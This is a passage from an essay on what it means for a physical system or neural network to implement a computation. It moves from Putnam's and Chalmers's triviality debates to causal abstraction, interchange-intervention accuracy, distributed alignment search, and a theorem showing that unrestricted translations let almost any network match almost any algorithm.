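The rule about distinct regions excludes too much. A computer with virtual memory stores a variable wherever there is free space and tracks it with a pointer, so the variable has no fixed region. Variables in trained networks often lack distinct regions too, because several may correspond to directions that share the same neurons. Yet Chalmers couldn't just drop the rule. If any property of the whole system can count as a component, an analyst can take a system that implements the corresponding automaton whose states are unstructured labels, and define "the first component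 is 0" as being in any state whose label stands for a 0 in first place. Implementing a CSA then requires nothing more than implementing the simpler automaton. Chalmers thought a weaker requirement of independence might be enough, but left open how weak it could be.

Even so, Chalmers considered it a perfectly objective question whether a given system implements a given CSA, and he thought Searle's wall almost certainly doesn't implement WordStar. He did concede that computational descriptions are relative to an observer in a weak sense. Every system implements a trivial CSA with one state, and a brain presumably implements a great many, so people have to choose which to talk about. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that theories which avoid Putnam's conclusion still leave room for the weaker conclusion that the laws of nature allow a single system to implement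 different complex automata at the same time. So these conditions can rule out most candidate computations and still leave more than one.

### Which states belong together

Putnam's grouping looks absurd mainly because r₁ and r₃ have nothing in common except the label the analyst gave them. So perhaps a theory of implementation should allow only natural groups of physical states. Peter Godfrey-Smith made the best case for a restriction like this in 2009, and Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* sets out his argument in detail.

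The example is a simple vending machine that sells Coke for 15 cents and accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins. It has three states: holding nothing, holding 5 cents and holding 10 cents. After each coin, it gives out nothing, a Coke, or a Coke and 5 cents change. A bucket of water then replaces the mechanism. Each coin dropped in makes ripples, which leave the water in a new state and disturb the air above it in a unique way. Across all possible sequences of up to three coins, there are fifteen physical states. The analyst counts six of them as "holding nothing", four as "5 cents" and five as "10 cents". A device at the surface detects the disturbance in the air and delivers whatever a real machine would deliver.

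The bucket satisfies the conditionals, including those about coins that nobody dropped, because the grouping covers every possible sequence. It is Chalmers's input memory with a clever device added. Godfrey-Smith concluded that some constraint must limit which physical states can be grouped together, and Schiller thinks the argument also works against combinatorial-state automata (CSAs).

It is hard to say which groups are natural. Chalmers considered this answer to Putnam but did not use it, because he knew of no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would support it. If physical similarity decides what a system computes, computational descriptions also become less independent of physics. Part of their appeal is that the same program can run on very different materials, and philosophers who like them have usually wanted to say as little as possible about the physics.

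Schiller proposes a test that avoids the word "natural". Two physical states count as the same computational state only if swapping them would not change the system's later behavior. In a real vending machine, the "holding nothing" state after one sale can replace the "holding nothing" state after another, and the next customer gets the same result. In the bucket, a swap changes the later ripples, and the device at the surface then delivers the wrong things until someone rebuilds it. The test seems roughly right, though it works only if nobody may readjust the device after the swap. It may also be too strict for things that wear out. A machine holding nothing on its first day and the same machine holding nothing ten years later are in the same computational state, but swapping them could affect when the machine next jams.

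### Mechanisms and robust mappings

Piccinini's mechanistic account begins with what the parts of a system are for. According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*'s summary of his view, a state's causal and functional role within a computing mechanism identifies it, however an observer labels it. The paper's example is a transistor, which determines whether a given voltage opens a gate and what happens next, whatever anyone calls that voltage.

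The account also relies on rules, medium-independence and teleological functions, which Shagrir discusses together in *The Nature of Physical Computation*. A system computes if its function is to change some of its states according to a rule, and if the rule can be stated without mentioning what the states consist of. Digestion doesn't meet the second condition because it depends on the chemistry of food. A rock doesn't meet even the first, since alternating between A and B is not its function.

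This excludes the rock quickly, but what gives something a function is contentious. An engineer's intentions can give a device its function, and evolution can perhaps give an organ one, but Searle thought that even the heart's function reflects our interests. In trained networks, it is reasonable to say that GPT-2 as a whole is for predicting the next token, but much harder to say what an individual head is for. The heads that took over when Wang and colleagues knocked out the Name Movers may have the function of backing them up, or they may do something else and back them up only as a side effect. The mechanistic account is incomplete until this is settled, and measuring what the heads do will not settle it without a prior theory of how training confers functions.

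Neal Anderson and Piccinini defend a robust mapping account in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). Roughly, they require the system's own physical states and changes to carry the computation, so that the mapping only translates what is already there. Putnam's mapping fails this requirement because studying r₃ will never reveal that it counts as A. The analyst has to work out what the automaton does in the third interval. The account also needs a principled limit on how much a mapping may add, which is difficult to set because every mapping from physics to an algorithm discards some distinctions and groups others together. The limit may also depend on which physical description the analyst starts from.

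### How a network differs from a rock

Philosophers developed these conditions with brains and desktop computers in mind, and usually had to imagine the experiments that would test them. Geiger and colleagues imagine a science in which researchers could record any brain activity at any level of detail and change it with perfect precision. They point out that researchers are nearly in this position with artificial networks, where the only limit is how much computing the methods require.

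GPT-2 therefore lacks much of what made Putnam's construction possible. Putnam's analyst could decide afterwards what the rock's states meant, but GPT-2's developers had already fixed which numbers stand for which tokens, so an interpretation has to start from those inputs and arrive at those outputs. Nobody can make a bad interpretation fit by wrapping the model in a new device, as they could with the bucket. The network's parts are also already specified, and anyone can look up what each attention head reads and writes, though the steps of an algorithm may not correspond to these parts.

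The biggest difference is that researchers can test the counterfactuals for a network. They can change one word of the sentence and run it again, or intervene on a single head as Wang and colleagues did, whereas nobody knows what a rock would have done if its left half had been in some other state at 12:02. Nothing outside the network interferes, and apart from tiny rounding differences the same activations always lead to the same result, so Chalmers's strong conditionals become predictions that an experiment can refute. Researchers can test only a sample of them, because GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows more than 10²³ prompts of just five tokens.

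One of Chalmers's loopholes still applies when we move from rocks to neural networks. If every different input produces a different pattern of activations in some layer, that layer contains a record of the input, like the recorder that turned a machine for printing zeros into a prime tester. Geiger and colleagues discuss a triviality result for neural networks that Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025. The theorem assumes that the layers lose almost no information, and it places no limit on the mapping.

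## Causal abstraction as a test of what a network computes

To check whether a neural network meets conditions like Chalmers's, researchers need to describe the network and the algorithm in the same terms. The theory of causal abstraction describes both as causal models. Geiger and colleagues argue that it is the right framework for the problem of implementation, although its developers were not working on that problem.

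### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a pair *M* = (*V*, *F*), where *V* is a set of variables and *F* contains a rule, or mechanism, for working out each variable's value from the values of others. If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, the inputs determine a single value for every variable. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations and whose mechanisms come from its weights. A Turing machine can also be a causal model, with a variable for each square of tape, and so can Chalmers's automata with separate components.

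Geiger and colleagues' main example is a task that psychologists use to study abstract reasoning. It presents two pairs of objects, and the right answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The answer is yes for two circles followed by two squares, and also for a circle and a square followed by a star and a triangle. It is no for two circles followed by a star and a triangle. Humans and chimpanzees can do this task, but pigeons have not managed it, and some researchers argued that it requires a kind of symbolic system that neural networks are not.

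The obvious algorithm compares the members of each pair and then compares the two results. If each object is represented by one binary digit, the algorithm needs three XNOR gates, each of which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they differ.

- *B*₁ = XNOR(*A*₁, *A*₂)
- *B*₂ = XNOR(*A*₃, *A*₄)
- *C* = XNOR(*B*₁, *B*₂)

A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. For example, setting *B*₂ to 1 stops it from depending on *A*₃ and *A*₄ and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Choosing an input is also an intervention, on *A*₁ to *A*₄. Run(*M*, *i*) denotes the values that all the variables take when *M* runs under intervention *i*.

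An interchange intervention is a hard intervention that takes its constant from another run. The analyst picks a base input *b* and a source input *s*, runs the model on *b*, and sets some variable *X* to the value it has in Run(*M*, *s*). Suppose the base is (1, 1, 1, 0) and the source is (0, 1, 0, 0). On the base, *B*₁ is 1 and *B*₂ is 0, so *C* is 0. On the source, *B*₁ is 0 and *B*₂ is 1, so *C* is also 0. If *B*₁ takes its source value while the rest of the model runs on the base, both *B*₁ and *B*₂ are 0, and *C* becomes 1. Neither input produces a 1 by itself, so a network that also outputs 1 under this intervention can't just be repeating the source's answer.

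### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger and colleagues built a network for this task with four inputs, two layers of four neurons and one output. Each neuron applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. With the weights written as coefficients, the network is:

- First layer: *P*₁ = ReLU(*X*₁ − *X*₂), *P*₂ = ReLU(*X*₂ − *X*₁), *P*₃ = ReLU(*X*₃ − *X*₄), *P*₄ = ReLU(*X*₄ − *X*₃)
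- Second layer: *Q*₁ = ReLU(*P*₁ + *P*₂ − *P*₃ − *P*₄), *Q*₂ = ReLU(*P*₃ + *P*₄ − *P*₁ − *P*₂), *Q*₃ = ReLU(*P*₁ + *P*₂), *Q*₄ = ReLU(*P*₃ + *P*₄)
- Output: *Y* = ReLU(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂ − 0.99*Q*₃ − 0.99*Q*₄)

The mapping pairs each *A* with the corresponding *X*. It assigns *B*₁ the value 1 if the neurons *P*₁ and *P*₂ are equal and 0 if they are not, and does the same for *B*₂ with *P*₃ and *P*₄. It assigns *C* the value 1 if *Y* is 0 or less. The four *Q* neurons correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

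Here are the two inputs from before, followed by the interchange intervention on the neurons paired with *B*₁:

| Run | *P*₁ to *P*₄ | *Q*₁ to *Q*₄ | *Y* | *C* read from the network | *C* in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Source (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Base, with *P*₁ and *P*₂ from the source | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

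The minus signs in the output formula are essential. If the two weights were +0.99, *Y* in the last row would be 1.98 and *C* would wrongly be 0. The network would also fail on ordinary inputs such as (1, 0, 1, 0), where neither pair matches and the answer should be 1. A copy of the paper that prints these weights as 0.99 is missing the signs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger network of the same design, and its formula subtracts the same two terms.

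One successful swap doesn't prove much, but it is easy to check every swap in this network. The second layer uses *P*₁ and *P*₂ only through their sum, which is 0 if the first pair of inputs matches and 1 if it doesn't. The same goes for *P*₃ and *P*₄. In all four combinations of these sums, *Y* is 0 if the sums are equal and 0.01 if they differ, so the network agrees with the algorithm after every possible swap. The larger network uses three shapes instead of two digits and has 81 possible inputs. Its designers wrote a program to check that the match holds for interchange interventions on either variable or both. For interventions on both, there are 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources.

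The match breaks down if the neurons are forced into states that no input produces. Suppose the second pair of inputs matches, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ are both set to 1. They are equal, so the mapping gives *B*₁ the value 1, and the algorithm outputs 1. But *Y* is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which counts as 0. The formal definition avoids this by leaving the mapping undefined for such states. A network can therefore pass the test regardless of what it does in states it never reaches on its own.

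### Intervening and mapping in either order

The general definition has a low-level model *L*, here the network, and a high-level model *H*, here the algorithm. The analyst assigns each variable *X* of *H* a set Π*ₓ* of *L*'s variables, with no overlaps, and a function π*ₓ* that turns their values into a value of *X*. Some of *L*'s variables may be left over, like the *Q* neurons. These choices determine a function τ, which turns a state of the whole network into a state of the whole algorithm, and a function ω, which turns an intervention on the network into the matching intervention on the algorithm. *H* is a constructive abstraction of *L* if, for every intervention *i* to which ω applies,

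τ(Run(*L*, *i*)) = Run(*H*, ω(*i*)).

On the left, the analyst intervenes on the network, lets it run and maps the result to the algorithm. On the right, the analyst maps the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. Both routes must always give the same result, or in mathematical terms, the diagram must commute. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, arrive at the same condition from category theory, a general mathematics of structures and the mappings between them. The simple mapping account of implementation has a similar form, but on Putnam's reading it covers only what a system does when nobody intervenes on it.

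Trained networks rarely satisfy the condition exactly, so researchers measure how close they come. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the fraction of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) says that a perfect score for every variable means all possible interventions have the same effect in both models. For a question with two equally common answers, guessing gives about 50%, so a score of 60% is poor.

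The commuting condition compares every variable of the algorithm, but IIA uses less information. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the score uses only the algorithm's final output and ignores its variables and mechanisms. The inner variables affect the score indirectly, because they determine the algorithm's output after a swap.

### Looking at a layer from another angle

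In the hand-built network, each of the algorithm's variables has its own neurons. Networks that people train are usually less tidy, and a small example shows what can go wrong. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe a network with two neurons that computes "and":

- *H*₁ = 0.94*X*₁ − 0.34*X*₂
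- *H*₂ = 0.34*X*₁ + 0.94*X*₂
- The output is "true" if *H*₁ + *H*₂ − 1.8 is greater than 0.

The network gives the right answer on all four inputs. The natural hypothesis is that *H*₁ holds the first input and *H*₂ the second. To test it, we use (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and replace the base value of *H*₁ with the source value. The algorithm then has two true inputs and returns "true". The network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and returns "false", so the hypothesis fails.

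But the weights only rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, and the analyst can undo the rotation by defining *R*₁ = 0.94*H*₁ + 0.34*H*₂ and *R*₂ = −0.34*H*₁ + 0.94*H*₂. Then *R*₁ equals the first input and *R*₂ the second. Swapping *R*₁ in the same test puts the neurons at 0.60 and 1.28, and the total is 0.08, which gives "true". The first test failed on the same network because the analyst assumed that each variable had its own neuron.

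The change from *H*₁ and *H*₂ to *R*₁ and *R*₂ is a translation, a reversible re-description of the activations in new coordinates. It is a one-to-one function τ from the old states onto the new ones, so it loses no information. If *F* takes the old variables from one set of values to the next, the translated mechanism is τ∘*F*∘τ⁻¹, which converts the new variables back to the old ones, applies *F* and converts the result to the new variables. A rotation is one of the simplest translations, but others can be arbitrarily complicated.

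Nobody can guess the right rotation for a layer with hundreds of neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one by training, while leaving the network's own weights alone:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the activations of one layer for each.
2. Rotate both sets of activations.
3. In the base's rotated activations, replace the coordinates set aside for the algorithm's variable with the source's.
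4. Rotate back, and let the network continue from there.
5. Compare its output with what the algorithm gives after the same swap, and adjust the rotation slightly to bring them closer.

If *h_b* and *h_s* are the layer's activations on the base and the source, the network continues from *R*⁻¹(*K R h_b* + *S R h_s*). Here *R* is the rotation, *S* keeps only the coordinates set aside for the variable, and *K* keeps only the rest. The researcher still chooses the algorithm, the layer and the number of coordinates. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a version that also learns the number of coordinates, and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

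### What the search found in trained networks

Geiger, Wu and their colleagues used DAS on a network trained on the two-pairs task. Each object was a list of random numbers, and the network always gave the right answer, even for objects that were not in its training data. They first tried to match *B*₁ and *B*₂ to groups of neurons in the first layer, and the best match had an IIA of 60%. When they used a learned rotation of that layer, the IIA was 100%. They concluded that the network implements the algorithm with two comparisons, in a form that inspecting single neurons would not reveal.

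The failure of the neuron groups is a little less conclusive than it sounds, because the search covered only blocks of neighbouring neurons and missed at least one better grouping. When the researchers replaced a learned rotation with the nearest arrangement that kept neurons whole, they got 73%, though that is still far below 100%.

They also tested a rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and does all the comparing in the final step. It too solves the task perfectly, so nobody could rule it out from the network's answers alone. Its IIA did not exceed 55% in any layer. This is good evidence that the test can discover something about the network, because the two algorithms give the same answer on every input but one matches the network's internals better.

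The researchers then used a second rotation to look for a smaller set of coordinates, within those for *B*₁, that held only the identity of the first object. They found none that did better than chance, which suggests that this part of the network stores whether the objects match but not what they are.

The same check had the opposite result for BERT, an early language model, which the researchers had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi", and adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of entailment. The algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a "not" and another for whether the first word entails the second. Its IIA in the ninth layer was 100%. But the coordinates for the second variable split almost perfectly, at 98%, into one set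 for each word. The network was apparently storing the two words there and had not yet computed the relation between them. The swap succeeded anyway because replacing both words also replaces their relation, so the perfect IIA did not show that the network had computed it.

DAS searches for whichever mapping makes the hypothesis come out true, which is an obvious worry because Putnam's analyst did much the same with the rock. The researchers tried DAS on networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the two-pairs task. DAS couldn't raise the score in small networks, but it did in layers far wider than the 16 numbers of input, where the search had more random structure to exploit. The researchers presented this experiment as a check that DAS can't create new behaviour out of random structure, but the results from the wide networks suggest that it can.

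The best safeguard is to test the rotation on swaps not used to find it. The 2023 scores were measured on the data used to train the rotation, and each was the best of three attempts. Later work generally does better. For example, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measures IIA on new interventions.

A proposed interpretation can clearly fail when tested on new cases. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in column addition, in two versions of a language model at different stages of training. If some set of rotated coordinates held the carry, swapping their values between two problems should change one digit of the answer in a predictable way. On problems held back for testing, the swap produced exactly the predicted answer 1.6% of the time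 in one version and 12.5% in the other. It did no better on the problems used to select the rotation. The models may still keep a carry in another layer or in a form that no rotation reveals, but the hypothesis as stated failed. Putnam's analyst could not have failed in this way, because there were no further cases on which to test the interpretation.

### Implementation as abstraction after translation

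Geiger and colleagues propose that to implement a computation is to pass this test. A system *L* implements a computation *H* if and only if *H* is a constructive abstraction of some translation of *L*, where the translation belongs to a suitable class. For the trained network, rotations are enough. They consider this a precise version of Chalmers's idea that implementing a computation means having the same causal structure.

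They test the proposal on an awkward case of their own, a circuit they call *M*\*. It has the same four inputs as the three-gate algorithm and gives the same answers, but its inside is different:

- *D*₁ = XNOR(*A*₁, *A*₂)
- *D*₂ = 1 if both pairs match or neither does, and 0 otherwise, worked out from all four inputs in one step
- *C* = *D*₂

*D*₁ compares the first pair, but nothing uses the result. No variable holds the comparison of the second pair. If the analyst pairs *B*₁ with *D*₁ and repeats the earlier swap, with (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base and (0, 1, 0, 0) as the source, *D*₁ changes from 1 to 0 and the output stays at 0. The algorithm gives 1 for the same swap, so *M*\* fails the test.

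It passes after a translation. Let *B*₁ be *D*₁, and let *B*₂ be XNOR(*D*₁, *D*₂). This is reversible, since each combination of *D*₁ and *D*₂ gives a different combination of *B*₁ and *B*₂:

| *D*₁ | *D*₂ | *B*₁ | *B*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the base run, *D*₁ is 1 and *D*₂ is 0, which translates as *B*₁ = 1 and *B*₂ = 0. The swap changes *B*₁ to 0 and leaves *B*₂ at 0. According to the table, the analyst must then set *D*₁ to 0 and *D*₂ to 1. The output becomes 1, as the algorithm requires. The same method works for every other swap.

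It works because the analyst has in effect calculated the algorithm's output and written it into *D*₂, the circuit's output, which makes the success suspicious. In the circuit, setting *B*₁ to 0 means fixing *D*₁ at 0 and replacing the gate for *D*₂ with one that takes only *A*₃ and *A*₄ as inputs and outputs 1 when they differ. This changes the gate's wiring and function, which goes well beyond giving it a new value.

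Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that *M*\* implements the three-gate algorithm, though they admit that many people will feel it doesn't really do so. Using the translated variables, an analyst can control the circuit completely and correctly answer every what-if question that the algorithm raises. The interventions are also modular: the analyst can change *B*₁ and *B*₂ in either order with the same result, and a second change to *B*₁ cancels the first. Geiger and colleagues think people doubt the implementation because the algorithm explains *M*\* poorly. A good explanation would also help to predict what a system does with untried inputs.

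This reply keeps the definition simple, but it gives "implements" a weaker meaning than most interpretability researchers do. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), for example, takes a high IIA to mean that a network faithfully implements the hypothesis. Someone who reads that *M*\* faithfully implements the hypothesis would wrongly expect to find two comparisons feeding into a third.

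Something like *M*\* could also arise in a language model, and with a much simpler translation. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. The neuron records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but no other part of the model uses it. A researcher could then intervene on a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Replacing the value along it in a sentence about a man with the value from a sentence about a woman would also push the verb towards the plural, and a strong enough push would change "is" to "are". The model would seem to use gender to choose the verb, although the new neuron affects nothing.

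As they describe it, this example would fail the full commuting condition. An algorithm that makes verbs plural for women gives "are" for an unaltered sentence about one woman, while the model gives "is". But a researcher who only tried swaps between men and women could miss this mismatch. Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching the network under intervention is necessary for a faithful interpretation but not sufficient.

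### Searle's worries after the test

The test rules out the wall that runs WordStar, at least as Searle described it. To claim that the wall passes, someone would have to say which parts of it hold which of the program's variables, and what would happen if those parts took the values they have on other inputs. Searle's pattern of molecular movements doesn't specify either. Once an analyst has fixed the algorithm, the mapping and the set of inputs, the network's behavior under intervention determines the IIA, as the failed search for the carry shows.

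The argument about symbols is separate. The commuting condition involves only variables, values and mechanisms, so a network can satisfy it without anyone treating its activations as symbols. Searle could accept every result of this kind as the discovery of a pattern and still deny that anyone had found a computation. Geiger and colleagues hold that satisfying the condition is enough for a network to implement a computation. No experiment could settle this disagreement, because both sides expect the same result from every intervention.

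The test also requires somebody to describe the physical object as a causal model first, because Geiger and colleagues treat implementation as a relation between two causal models. Engineers' conventions provide that description for a network on a chip, but for a brain or a wall, choosing the description is part of working out what the object computes.

The test also doesn't fix what the values of a variable mean. Suppose that *B*₁ and *B*₂ were 1 when a pair differs and 0 when it matches. The last gate would work as before, because two digits are equal if and only if their opposites are. The hand-built network also passes the test for this version of the algorithm, with the same neurons and swaps. So whether 1 stands for "same" or "different" is as much a matter of convention as which voltage counts as 1 in Searle's computer. The choice is harmless, since one version can be converted into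 the other without changing any predictions.

By contrast, the choice of permitted translations affects which algorithms pass. If analysts may use any translation, almost every algorithm that gives the network's answers will pass. Someone who denies that *M*\* implements the three-gate algorithm therefore needs a reason to exclude the translation that makes it pass. The commuting condition can't provide one, because the translation satisfies it.

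## The proof that almost any network can be matched to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any network passes the causal abstraction test for almost any algorithm if nothing limits the translations an analyst may use. Without such a limit, the test can't tell algorithms apart. The theorem covers interchange interventions, including those that swap several variables at once and those that take values from runs that already contain a swap. The analyst must still translate the network one layer at a time and can't reinterpret its inputs or its answers.

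Theorem 1 states that some translation of the network passes the test for the algorithm if five assumptions hold:

1. Someone could list all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This is true of all finite strings of text and all images of a given size.
2. Each layer keeps different inputs distinct. Two inputs never produce the same activations, so every layer still holds enough information to identify the input.
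3. Every answer is possible from every layer. For each layer and each answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer, without a tie.
4. The algorithm fits into the network. Each variable can have its own neuron, in an order that matches the algorithm's order of computation, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task, which means that it gives the same answer as the algorithm on every input.

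Because of the fifth assumption, "any algorithm" means any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability one, provided that its activations are real numbers that are never rounded. They also ran small trained networks on 1,280,000 random inputs, ten times over, and never found two inputs with the same activations. The third assumption can fail for language models, because a few tokens may not be the top choice under any setting of the last layer. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely matters in practice.

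The assumptions exclude some networks. The hand-built network for the two-pairs task violates the second assumption because its first layer computes only differences, so it has the same activations for a pair of 0s as for a pair of 1s. No translation of that layer could recover the first object's identity from it.

### Building a translation to order

The proof constructs the translation layer by layer, roughly as follows:

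1. List every set of activations that the layer can have, on any input and after any swap in an earlier layer.
2. Describe each set in new coordinates, chosen so that every single coordinate has a different value for each entry in the list. This is possible because there are more real numbers than there are entries in any list. Each coordinate alone now identifies the state of the whole layer.
3. Give each of the algorithm's variables in this layer one coordinate. To read the variable, use the coordinate to look up which run produced it, and work out what value the algorithm would give the variable in that run.
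4. A swap mixes coordinates from different runs. The resulting combination is usually not in the list, so the analyst is still free to decide which activations it stands for. Work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and pick unused activations that make the rest of the network give that answer.
5. Move to the next layer. The activations picked in step 4 remain distinct there, so the same method works again.

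The analyst never runs out of activations in step 4. If one setting of a layer clearly produces an answer, so does every setting close enough to it, and there are uncountably many of these.

The two-pairs task with binary digits shows how much freedom this gives. It has 16 inputs, numbered from 0 to 15 by reading the four digits as a binary number. Suppose a network meets the five assumptions and has a three-neuron layer, which the analyst translates into one coordinate for *B*₁, one for *B*₂ and a spare. Input number *n* gets the coordinates (*n*, *n*, *n*). The base (1, 1, 1, 0) is number 14 and the source (0, 1, 0, 0) is number 4, so replacing the base's *B*₁ coordinate with the source's gives (4, 14, 14), which no input produces.

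The three-gate algorithm answers yes on this task exactly when the number of 1s is even. A rival algorithm could therefore count the 1s. Let its *B*₁ be the number of 1s among the first three digits and its *B*₂ be the last digit, and let it answer 1 if their sum is even. The two algorithms agree on all 16 inputs but disagree about this swap:

| | Three-gate algorithm | Counting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
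| *B*₁, read from input 4 | 0, because the first pair differs | 1, because there is one 1 |
| *B*₂, read from input 14 | 0, because the second pair differs | 0, because the last digit is 0 |
| Answer after the swap | 1 | 0 |
| What (4, 14, 14) stands for | Activations that make the network output 1 | Activations that make the network output 0 |

Both algorithms pass because each has its own translation. Swaps in this layer can produce 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combinations of coordinates, but only 16 occur without a swap. The analyst uses the algorithm to choose activations for the other 4,080.

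For this to work, the network's later layers only have to turn the chosen activations into an answer, without necessarily comparing or counting anything. The circuit *M*\* passed in much the same way, and the theorem shows that the method works for nearly every network and every algorithm that gives the right answers.

### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's recorder

Sutter and colleagues don't discuss the philosophical literature, but Geiger and colleagues describe their theorem as a stronger version of the triviality arguments of Putnam and Searle. Its premises resemble Putnam's in some places and differ in others:

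| Putnam's rock | The network in Theorem 1 |
|---|---|
| The rock is never in the same total state twice. | No two inputs give a layer the same activations. |
| The analyst groups the rock's states to fit the automaton's history. | The analyst groups the values of each coordinate to fit the algorithm's variables. |
| The construction covers one run, without inputs. | The construction covers every input and every interchange intervention. |
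| Nothing fixes what any of the rock's states mean. | The inputs and answers keep their usual meanings. |
| The rock's behavior doesn't matter. | The network has to give the algorithm's answers already. |

The last row makes the theorem weaker than the result about rocks. It is closer to Putnam's other claim, that any system with the right input-output behavior implements every automaton with that behavior. Chalmers could answer this claim by asking what the system would do in other circumstances, but that answer doesn't work against the theorem. If someone carries out any of the 4,080 swaps, the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The dependence is causal and reliable, even for swaps that nobody has tried.

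The way round Chalmers's conditions is one that he had noticed himself. He saw that an automaton whose states have separate parts becomes easy to implement if every part keeps a record of all the others, but he calculated that such a system would soon outgrow the universe. In the theorem, the records take up no extra room. A real number has infinitely many digits, so one coordinate can identify the state of an entire layer. (Actual computers round their numbers, so strictly speaking the proof describes an idealised network.)

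Chalmers also worried that his account would become trivial if any property of the whole system could count as a component. A translated coordinate is such a property because it can depend on every neuron in the layer, and the theorem shows that his worry was justified.

He suggests, without developing the idea, that each transition should have a uniform causal mechanism behind it. This requirement might still exclude the construction, which picks the activations for each swap separately, but someone would have to specify how uniform the mechanism must be.

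### Trained translations for trained and random networks

A proof that a translation exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained translations of different kinds and measured IIA on swaps held out from training. The simplest kind, the identity translation, leaves the neurons as they are, and a search matches neurons to variables. Linear translations are essentially the rotations that distributed alignment search (DAS) learns. For non-linear translations, they used reversible networks, which are neural networks whose inputs can always be recovered exactly from their outputs.

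The first experiments used the two-pairs task. Each object was a list of four numbers, and the network had three layers of 16 neurons and answered more than 99% of questions correctly. The experiments tested three algorithms: the one with two comparisons, one that compares only the first pair separately and does everything else in one step, and the one that stores the first object.

The apparent location of the comparisons depended on the kind of translation. With linear translations, the first two algorithms had a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which might suggest that the network had finished with the separate comparisons by then. With a reversible ten-layer network as the translation, their IIA was close to 100% in all three layers.

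High scores didn't require a trained network either. In the first layer of networks with random weights, the most complex translation reached an IIA of over 80% for the algorithm with two comparisons in the best of five attempts. Guessing would give about 50%. As training progressed, simpler translations gradually began to score well too.

An experiment with a different task makes the problem clearer, because this time the researchers knew which algorithm each network used. The input was three pairs of objects, and the answer was yes if the second pair matched and at least one of the others did. One algorithm, And-Or-And, checks whether the first two pairs both match, checks whether the last two both match, and answers yes if either check succeeds. The other, And-Or, checks whether the second pair matches, checks whether either of the other pairs matches, and answers yes if both checks succeed.

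Sutter and colleagues used interchange interventions during training to make one network hold the variables of And-Or-And in its second layer, and another hold the variables of And-Or. With linear translations, the algorithm they had trained into each network scored about 100%, while the other algorithm scored about 75% on the first network and 65% on the second. With reversible networks as the translations, these differences almost vanished, and both algorithms reached 100% on the second network. Linear translations could therefore identify which algorithm the researchers had trained into each network, but the more powerful translations could not.

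They also tried the name task on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. They tested models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. The algorithm was simpler than the one Wang and colleagues proposed for GPT-2 small. It labels the two names A and B in order of appearance, and one variable records whether the pattern is ABAB or ABBA. In the sentence about Mary and John, John appears second and then gives the drink, so the pattern is ABBA and the answer is A, or Mary. The researchers intervened on the middle layer by swapping half of its coordinates.

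Only the two larger models learned the task. But with reversible networks as translations, the IIA was 100% for models of all four sizes before training, when their weights were random. After full training, it was lower for the two smallest models. Sutter and colleagues suspect that late in training the activations of these models concentrate in a few directions, which makes the necessary information harder to reach.

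The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A reversible network with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before the first step. Linear translations came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

These results were mostly the same when the researchers repeated the experiment on five copies of the 410-million-weight model, each trained from different random weights. One copy never learned the task. On another, the researchers couldn't find a match even with a reversible network, which they attribute to not tuning its training enough.

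### The algorithm that stayed near 50%

On the two-pairs task, one algorithm, which stores the first object, didn't match the network under any translation. Its IIA was about 50% with the identity, linear and reversible translations. This looks like a counterexample to the theorem, or at least evidence that the network doesn't use this algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues think that the right translation exists but that their reversible networks were too small to represent it. They give three pieces of evidence:

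- No two inputs ever produced the same activations, so the identity of the first object was still recoverable in principle.
- When they trained a reversible network on only 1,000 swaps, it scored over 99% on those same swaps. When they used 1,280,000, it could not get above 55% even on the swaps it was trained on.
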